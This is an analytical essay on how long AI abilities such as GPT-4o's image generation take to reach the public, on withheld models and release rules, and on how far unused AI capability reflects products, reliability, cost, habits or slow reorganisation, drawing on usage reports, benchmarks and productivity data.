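A model can pass a test months before the public can use the ability that the test measured. In between, the ability usually goes through several steps, each with its own date:

1. A trained model has the ability.
2. The developer's own staff use it.
3. Programmers can buy it through an API.
4. A company puts it in a product.
5. The product switches it on by default.
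6. Many people use it.

"Deployed" can mean any of the last four. Someone studying how quickly schools reacted to reasoning models could measure from September 2024, when OpenAI released the first one, or from August 2025, when GPT-5 began to use reasoning without users having to request it. Few of ChatGPT's free users used reasoning models before the second date, so the schools would look slower if measured from the first.

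The steps don't always come in this order. Programmers could buy access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic's engineers had Claude Code to run it in. A company can also undo a step, as OpenAI did when it removed automatic reasoning for free users four months after releasing GPT-5.

Even the first step is hard to date, because an ability that works half the time may or may not count. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in a podcast from OpenAI (2025) that there is "no point everyone agrees where it's suddenly useful". He recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked ChatGPT ten hard questions the night before its launch and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Staff were unsure whether the model was good enough to release.

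### GPT-4o's image generation

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 as a single network that could take in and produce text, sound and images. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) included pictures the model had made of a robot typing a diary and then tearing the page in half, with the writing still legible. That week OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted another picture made by the model, of a person writing on a blackboard, which VentureBeat found convincingly photorealistic. But the version OpenAI released could only produce text.

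For the next ten months, ChatGPT made its images with DALL-E 3, an older, separate model. Lambert (2025) explains in *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality* that GPT-4o rewrote the user's request in more detail and passed it to DALL-E 3. Only text could pass between the two models, so users couldn't get good results by uploading a photograph and asking for a new version of it.

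On 25 March 2025, GPT-4o replaced DALL-E 3 as ChatGPT's default image generator. Google had already released a similar feature in one of its Gemini models. OpenAI announced in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) that free users would get the feature the same day, but high demand from paying users delayed free users' access until 27 March.

| Step | Date for GPT-4o's images |
|---|---|
| In a trained model | by 13 May 2024 |
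| Used by OpenAI's staff | by 13 May 2024, at least for demonstrations |
| In ChatGPT, on by default | 25 March 2025 (paying users), from 27 March (free users) |
| Used by many people | within about a week |
| Sold to programmers | after the public launch; OpenAI promised it within weeks |

More than 130 million people made over 700 million images with ChatGPT's new image generator in about its first week, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. Many turned family photographs into cartoons in the style of the Japanese film studio Ghibli. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the podcast that 5% of India's internet users tried the feature over one weekend.

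### What happened in the ten months

In its May 2024 announcement, OpenAI named three pieces of unfinished work: technical infrastructure, "usability via post-training" and safety. It didn't say how long it expected each to take, and it has never said how much of the ten-month delay each caused. Even so, when the feature came out, VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI's reasons for holding it back "still remain unknown publicly", and Lambert saw "no clear signs of why this took so long".

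The extra training is the best documented of the three. Gabriel Goh, who led the research, described "many months of small improvements" to Robison in *OpenAI rolls out image generation powered by GPT-4o to ChatGPT*. ETCentric's *OpenAI Delivers Native GPT-4o Image Generator to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that he also told the Wall Street Journal about a year-long effort in which human trainers pointed out typos and badly drawn hands and faces in generated images. The model OpenAI released therefore almost certainly had different weights from the one it first showed, although they shared a name and probably a base model.

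Small improvements can make a large difference to an image with many parts. Goh pointed out that a typo in a small piece of text can make the whole image unusable. Suppose a model is making a ten-line restaurant menu and gets each line right 90% of the time. The whole menu will be right in about 35% of attempts (0.9^10). If training raises the accuracy of each line to 99%, the whole menu will be right about 90% of the time. Chen thought the feature succeeded because people often got the picture they wanted on the first try and didn't have to "pick the best out of a grid".

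Infrastructure was also an obstacle. GPT-4o represents a picture as a grid of tokens, and a separate decoder turns the tokens into an image over several passes while other software checks it against OpenAI's rules, according to *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025). Generating an image could take up to a minute. At first the system couldn't pause a request once it had started, so engineers rebuilt it within days of the launch to let free users' requests wait in a queue. OpenAI also slowed the release of other features and borrowed computing power from its researchers, according to Digital Watch's *Sam Altman says GPT-4o demand overwhelmed OpenAI’s GPU supply*. But since OpenAI launched without enough capacity, a shortage of computers probably didn't determine the launch date.

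It is harder to tell how much of the delay was for safety. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) warned that the model's ability to make realistic pictures and alter uploaded ones brought new risks. The company trained a reasoning model on its written safety rules and used it to find gaps in them. OpenAI also became more permissive. The first DALL-E product couldn't make pictures of people, and when the OpenAI podcast's host asked why such limits had loosened, one of the guests credited both better controls and a "cultural shift". Some of the delay may therefore have come from OpenAI's earlier, stricter view of what to allow.

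There was probably some product overhang, because GPT-4o could already draw in May 2024 and ChatGPT gave it no way to do so. Measuring how much would require putting the May 2024 weights into the March 2025 product and counting the usable pictures. OpenAI hasn't published such a test, and the samples it showed in May 2024 don't help much, since it could choose the best ones. If the early model drew only one menu in three correctly, much of what people enjoyed in 2025 wasn't yet possible when GPT-4o launched.

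### Where other abilities waited

The next table compares this delay with those in the earlier cases.

| Ability | From | To | Months | Where it waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's text generation | API, June 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 29 | between the API and a public product |
| Following plain instructions | InstructGPT on the API, January 2022 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 10 | between the API and a public product |
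| Reasoning in ChatGPT | first reasoning model, September 2024 | GPT-5's automatic choice, August 2025 | 11 | between the product and its default setting |
| Claude Code | internal release, November 2024 | public preview, February 2025 | 3 | between the developer's staff and the public |
| GPT-4o's images | demonstration, May 2024 | ChatGPT, March 2025 | 10 | between the trained model and any release |

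The lags depend on which dates we choose, as the two rows that end with ChatGPT show. Claude Code's lag doubles to six months if we count until its general release in May 2025.

The weights also changed before public release in every row. Even Claude Code, the shortest case, reached the public with a newer model than the one Anthropic's engineers had started with. The lags therefore measure how long the public waited, including any time the developer spent improving the model, rather than how long a finished ability went without a product.

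### Ability that a developer holds back

GPT-4o's voice shows a different kind of delay. In May 2024 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's old voice system couldn't laugh or sing, and presented GPT-4o as the fix. Ten months later, Lambert noted that ChatGPT's voice mode "won't even sing". ChatGPT was already playing the model's speech to users, so singing needed no new interface. Lambert expected singing to arrive as OpenAI relaxed its restrictions, which suggests that the company was deliberately holding it back.

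The overhang formula includes this gap too, but closing it requires a different remedy. Someone can build a missing product, even an outsider with API access, but a better interface won't help if the developer is withholding the ability. The developer has to change its mind or make the ability safe enough to release. Reporting withheld ability separately from product overhang is therefore clearer, even though users can't do the task in either case.

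In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its ability to hack software. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The model was deployed only for those organisations. Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them in practice. This partly supports Anthropic's reason for the restriction.

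On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. It announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that safeguards would send some requests to a weaker model, so customers would not always get Fable 5's answer. Someone who asked for help securing their own website might get the weaker model's advice and conclude that Fable 5 wasn't very good at security.

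When harmful requests are rare, it is hard to avoid diverting harmless ones by mistake. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will send 950 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones to the weaker model, so about 91% of the requests it diverts are harmless. If a better filter flags only 0.1% of harmless requests, it diverts only 999 of them. Better filters can therefore give honest users more of a model's ability without changing the model.

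On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Anthropic already has products in which it could sell these models, so this too is withholding. The company will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into making models more capable, which delays an earlier step, the developer's own use.

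### What the public can judge from experience

Someone who judged AI by ChatGPT's pictures in early 2025 was judging DALL-E 3, a model from 2023. A developer's staff can be using much newer models than the public. A pre-release version of Fable 5 wrote much of the new version of Bun, which Jarred Sumner merged almost four weeks before the public could use the model. The restricted models of 2026 widen this gap, because a company can now have a finished model that it doesn't intend to sell for some time.

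But a company's own employees can also misjudge its models, because knowing what a model can do isn't enough to predict how people will use it. Chen said that staff get used to a new ability so quickly that they struggle to imagine how it will strike someone who has never seen it. Orosz reports that OpenAI's engineers had planned for about as much growth as DALL-E 3 had brought in 2023, and Turley said that you "only find out by shipping".

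A release can have a large effect without a new model. A model called GPT-4o had been out for ten months when its pictures spread across India. Anthropic's Cowork brought an existing kind of agent to people who would never have opened a terminal. These effects can last. According to OpenAI's *Inside image generation's Renaissance moment*, people were making over 1.5 billion images a week in ChatGPT by May 2026. That was about twice as many as in the first week, though by then they had a newer image generator.

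Changing only a default can also turn a rare problem into a common one. Suppose a feature gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 uses. If people have to look for it in a menu and use it 10,000 times a day, it gives dangerous advice about once every ten days. If the company turns it on by default for everyone and use rises to 100 million times a day, that happens about 1,000 times a day. A test of the model would give the same result before and after the change.

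### Rules that depend on a release

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that the law require rigorous testing and auditing of powerful models. He said the release of models that fall short "should be blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But a regulator can reverse a release only if something prompts it to re-examine the model.

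A rule that requires testing only when a company releases a new model might not cover later changes to the product. If a company lets an approved chat model run commands and send emails from users' accounts, the model can do damage that the first test didn't cover, but the rule doesn't require another test.

When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o, it published an addendum to the model's existing safety report the same day, which was more than such a rule would have required. A law could require the same whenever a product gains a new kind of output, new tools or a much larger audience. It would need a threshold for each, since companies change their products constantly. Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code within two months in the spring of 2026, and if each had needed a regulator's approval, the repairs might have needed it too.

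Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, had a different objection to Amodei's proposal. He argued that restricting the deployment of powerful AI doesn't address catastrophic risks, so governments must restrict its development worldwide. A rule about release takes effect only after a model exists and its developer may have used it for months, so it does little about dangers that arise inside the company. A limit on development could prevent those dangers, but governments would have to detect training that a company hasn't announced. The limit also wouldn't cover new products built on permitted models, so a government that was also worried about those would need rules for products as well.

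## How much of what AI can do goes unused, and are products the reason?

An ability can go unused even when it is on sale and switched on by default. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) is the best-known attempt to measure how often this happens. It examines the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them, which is much wider than product overhang.

### What OpenAI counted

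OpenAI counted reasoning tokens to measure how much subscribers to ChatGPT's $20-a-month Plus plan used its models' "thinking capabilities". The "power user", at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much reasoning as the "typical user", the median subscriber.

Part of this difference comes from sending more messages. The power user used about 2.9 times as much reasoning per message as the typical user, so someone who also sent 2.4 times as many messages would use about seven times as much in total.

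The figure measures how unequally people who pay for the same product use it, which is very unequally, but not how much ability is wasted. The ratio would still be seven if every subscriber used twice as much reasoning, and it would fall if only the heaviest users cut back, even though nobody else would gain anything. Many people also have few questions that need long reasoning, and more tokens wouldn't improve their answers.

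The count also depends on OpenAI's settings. Eleven days before the report came out, OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's standard reasoning time. After a change like that, customers use less of AI's ability by the report's measure, even if they ask the same questions. OpenAI admits the measure is "an imperfect proxy" because it doesn't capture the most that AI tools can do. It believes the true gap is larger, since the comparison leaves out its most advanced customers.

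OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that subscribers in the leading countries used three times as much reasoning per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. But OpenAI acknowledges that subscribers in poorer countries may be unusually keen, because a $20 subscription takes a larger share of income there.

In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) used these figures to promote OpenAI for Countries, the programme he runs to form partnerships between the company and governments. He wrote that the differences "already translate into real productivity gains". The report's main support for this is a survey of 9,000 workers, in which those who used more advanced features also reported saving more time. But an analyst who works with spreadsheets all day has more use for such features than a receptionist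 does, and more time to save, so the survey can't show that the receptionist would gain by using them more.

*OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, from the German technology site heise online, makes a similar objection. OpenAI reported that 19% of active users on its Enterprise plan had never used data analysis, and the article points out that some of them may have no data to analyse. It adds that AI may not be ready for use everywhere, and that OpenAI would benefit most from greater use. Job type is a weaker explanation for the 14% who had never used reasoning, since most office work includes an occasional difficult question.

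Benedict Evans blames the product. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he calls OpenAI's talk of a gap between what models can do and what people do with them "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit" (a product that many people want and keep using). He argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and can't think of anything to do with it on most days.

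Evans and Boris Cherny may be describing the same problem. If a model could help these people every day but ChatGPT doesn't show them how, the product is at fault and there is an overhang in something close to Cherny's sense. There is no overhang if the model couldn't help them, but OpenAI's usage figures would look the same either way.

### Tasks in theory and tasks in practice

In March 2026 Anthropic published a study that compares what people use Claude for with an estimate of what language models could help with. The estimate comes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. They gave a task 1 point if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, half a point if the model would need additional software to do that, and zero otherwise.

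Anthropic's measure, "observed exposure", starts from the tasks that these ratings count as possible. A task counts as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gets full weight if Claude does it automatically and half weight if a person works on it with Claude. Anthropic then averages these weights across each occupation's tasks, counting a task more if it takes up more of the working day.

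For computing and mathematical occupations, the theoretical figure was 94% and the observed figure 33%. Observed coverage was much higher in a few individual occupations. The Decoder gives 74.5% for computer programmers, 70.1% for customer service representatives and 67.1% for data entry workers. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage.

Several things besides unused ability contribute to the 61-point gap between 94% and 33%. If a model could speed up every task in a job, and workers used Claude for all of them but stayed involved throughout, observed exposure would be only 50%, even though no ability was going unused. Someone who does the same work with ChatGPT adds nothing to the observed figure, because Anthropic can see only the use of its own models.

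The theoretical ratings reflect what language models could do in early 2023, and they only require a model to make a task twice as fast, which is a much lower standard than completing it. The law can also limit how models are used. The raters judged that a model could speed up authorising drug refills and informing pharmacies, but Anthropic hasn't seen Claude used for this. A pharmacist may need authorisation from a licensed person, however good the software is.

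The half-point ratings are the closest measure of product overhang because they mark tasks for which the raters thought someone still had to build software. About 29% of the Claude use in Anthropic's data was for such tasks. Some of that software has evidently appeared since 2023, though better models may also have made it unnecessary.

### Could AI have done the work?

We need tests on the kind of work people pay for to find out whether low use reflects low ability. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 freelance projects, including floor plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and data visualisations. Each came with a brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished work. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

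An AI agent received the brief and the files. Three people compared its work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Across all agents, the evaluators found poor quality in 46% of submissions, missing parts in 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in 18%. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and simple programming.

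Scores have risen quickly since then.

| Published | Best agent | Projects done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Opus 4.6 in Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both the models and the harness had improved. The Center ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and gave them a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the first agent's work until it accepted the work or the money ran out.

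A harness like this might have raised the October scores too, so poor elicitation could partly explain why the score was only 2.5%. The effect was probably small, because GPT-5.5, which is newer than any OpenAI model in the October test, scored only 6.3% in the improved harness, and GPT-5 would be unlikely to beat that. A business that kept such projects away from AI in 2025 was therefore mostly right about what AI could do.

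By November 2026 this had changed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If all 240 projects counted, Fable 5.2 completed about 99 of them and Fable 5.1 about 43. Anthropic announced the model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and no company could have reorganized its work around the 56 additional projects by the end of that month. A jump in ability therefore creates a good deal of unused ability by itself.

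The index leaves out jobs that involve teamwork or talking to the client, so a model that could do every project in it might still be bad at working with other people.

### Five reasons to leave an ability unused

People may leave a model's ability unused because nobody has built the right product, the results are unreliable or cost too much, users don't know what to ask for, or their employer hasn't reorganised its work. Most studies of adoption can't separate these causes because they compare people who differ in many ways at once.

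The design of METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) could be adapted to measure the separate benefits of better models, better products and knowing how to use them. In a small pilot, METR randomly assigned participants Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them up to eight hours of working time to make a model-training program run faster. With Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6. That difference measures the benefit of a better model. To measure the benefit of the product, a researcher could keep the model the same and randomly assign participants a chat window or an agent. Giving everyone the same agent and training half of them to use it would measure the benefit of knowing how to use it.

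Unreliability can make a model not worth using even when it succeeds fairly often. Suppose a trusted freelancer charges $200 for a job. An AI attempt costs $50, checking it takes $40 of the client's time, and if it fails the client has to hire the freelancer after all. With a 41.3% chance of success, the expected cost of trying the AI first is 50 + 40 + 0.587 × 200, or about $207, so the client is slightly better off going straight to the freelancer. At a success rate of 60%, the expected cost falls to $170.

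The client would do much better knowing in advance which jobs AI can do, but this is hard to guess. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on its projects that took people longer. The agents couldn't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some that take a person hours.

Partly correct work can also take a long time to make usable. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models on tasks that the research group's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average. An employee would still have to find and fix what was wrong or missing, which may take longer than doing the task from scratch.

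If unreliability is the main obstacle, we would expect people to try AI on a task, give up after failures and return when a better model arrives, even if the product stays the same. Cherny fits this pattern, since he suddenly switched to having Claude write all of his code with Opus 4.5. We would also expect use to grow fastest where mistakes are easy to detect, as they are in much of programming.

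The cost of an AI attempt changes the same calculation. If the attempt in the example cost $20 instead of $50, the expected cost would drop to about $177 and the client should try it. At $150, the attempt would have to succeed 95% of the time to break even. That price is plausible, since the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, though many projects cost less than the limit.

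In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that many tasks already "can't justify paying for Fable 5.2". Their benchmark focuses on fields where they think the best models will have the most impact, such as chip design and finance. High scores in those fields are little help in judging whether a small estate agency should pay for the same model.

Cost can also limit which models free users get. Evans says that at least 90% of ChatGPT's users don't pay, and that OpenAI is selling advertisements partly so it can give them its more expensive models. To free users, the limits of the weaker default model look like the limits of AI, even though they get that model because stronger ones cost more.

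The clearest evidence for the cost explanation would be people using an unchanged model for new kinds of task after a price cut. Fable 5.2's price per token was 20% lower than Fable 5.1's, but the model was also much better, so its launch can't provide this evidence.

**Habits and knowledge** are the best explanation for at least some of the differences between ChatGPT subscribers. They have the same product at the same price, and many probably do similar work. Cherny himself didn't think of asking Claude Code to find his memory leak. A good test would be to train a randomly chosen group of people. If they are still using AI for more tasks six months later, and those tasks go well, they had been using it less because they didn't know what it could do. If they return to their old habits within weeks, Evans is more likely to be right, because they have seen what the product offers and don't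 want much of it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise **slow reorganisation** as the explanation in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful applications and adopting them. They expect the economic effects to take decades because people, companies and institutions change much more slowly than models do.

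Electric motors are the classic example. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but the main change in factories came after 1914–17, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, which follows the economic historian Paul David. Older factories had one large engine that drove all the machines through belts, and replacing it with an electric motor brought limited gains. The gains were larger when each machine had its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, but this meant redesigning the factory.

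An office can have the same difficulty. Suppose a report takes two days to write and then waits five days for approval. If AI cuts the writing to half a day, the writing is four times as fast, but the whole process only shrinks from 7 days to 5.5, or by 21%. Any further large gain would require changing how the company approves reports, which a better model or product won't do.

Rinehart also cites Daniel Gross's 2017 study of the farm tractor, which suggests that adoption can be slow because a suitable product doesn't exist yet. Early tractors suited wheat better than corn, and most corn growers had little use for one until manufacturers built a tractor that could work between the rows. Slow organisations therefore don't explain every historical case of slow adoption.

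If reorganisation is the main obstacle, companies with the same AI product should get very different results depending on how much they change their work. New companies, which have no old routines to replace, should benefit sooner. Established ones may become less productive at first. If a firm of 100 people hires five more to work out how to use AI and its output doesn't change, its productivity falls by nearly 5%. Economists use the term "J-curve" for a fall in productivity followed by a larger rise.

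Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, divides companies into three groups. Some have hired people to explore AI and become less productive for now. Most haven't really adopted it. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Since they can all buy much the same models, this suggests that a good deal depends on the company. But a shortage of products could produce the same three groups, because a software firm can buy mature coding agents while a construction firm may find nothing made for its work.

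**Missing products** would be the main reason AI capability goes unused if people who already had access to a model began doing new kinds of work as soon as they got a better way to use it. The data scientist who put up with a terminal to use Claude Code, and the marketing staff who now get recordings of new features from Claude Tag, are small examples of this. Programmers' high observed exposure also fits, since they have had the best agents for longest. But their exposure could also be high because their work is unusually easy to check and they are quicker than most to try new software.

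Nobody has measured what share of unused ability each of these reasons explains. The evidence for missing products as the reason is strongest for people who couldn't reach an existing agent, such as office workers who would never open a terminal, and weakest for differences between two people with the same subscription. One reason can also lead to another. A company may put off building its own AI tools because new models soon make much of a harness obsolete, which leaves its employees without a suitable product.

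### What the economy shows so far

AI has already affected the size of the US economy, but mostly through spending on AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the economy with and without the boom in data centres. He estimated that building and equipping them had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. The effect is small compared with the spending because he assumes that the US imports 75% of what it buys for data centres, and imports don't add to GDP. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the effect is about 0.6%.

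These figures don't measure how well anyone uses AI, because building a data centre adds to demand whether or not customers later find a use for its computers. Furman left productivity gains out of the calculation. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

US labour productivity, the output from an hour of work, had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total. In July he had given Feng a rough estimate that AI might have contributed about half a percentage point of that. Very little successful use would produce such a gain. If companies responsible for 10% of output became 5% more productive and the rest stayed the same, productivity across the economy would rise by 0.5%.

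Other economists disagree about whether there is a productivity boom at all. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the optimistic view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is now reaching the rising part of the J-curve. CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their workers and equipment.

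Timing is also a reason to doubt that AI caused much of the pickup in productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. It also finds that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, which would limit AI's overall effect even if it worked very well for the rest.

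Fortune (2026) reports that labour productivity has grown well, but total factor productivity, which also accounts for equipment and other inputs, has hardly grown since a surge after the pandemic. When a company buys its staff better machines, output per hour can rise even if the company uses its resources no more efficiently. The same two measures diverged in the mid-1990s, early in the internet boom, so weak growth in total factor productivity now doesn't rule out larger gains later. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, notes that labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half its rate between 1995 and 2004.

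Furman, who is optimistic about the next few years, told Feng that we use only a small part of what existing models can do, so productivity could rise even if the models stopped improving. He expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, well below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. An extra percentage point a year would make output per hour about 10% higher after a decade than it would otherwise be.

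Some benefits won't appear in these figures. RAND, a US research organisation, points out that GDP leaves out most of the value of free services such as chatbots. OpenAI's report describes a Belgian cancer patient who used ChatGPT to translate his medical reports and understand his treatment options. He says his quality of life would have been much lower without it, but a gain like that adds almost nothing to measured productivity.
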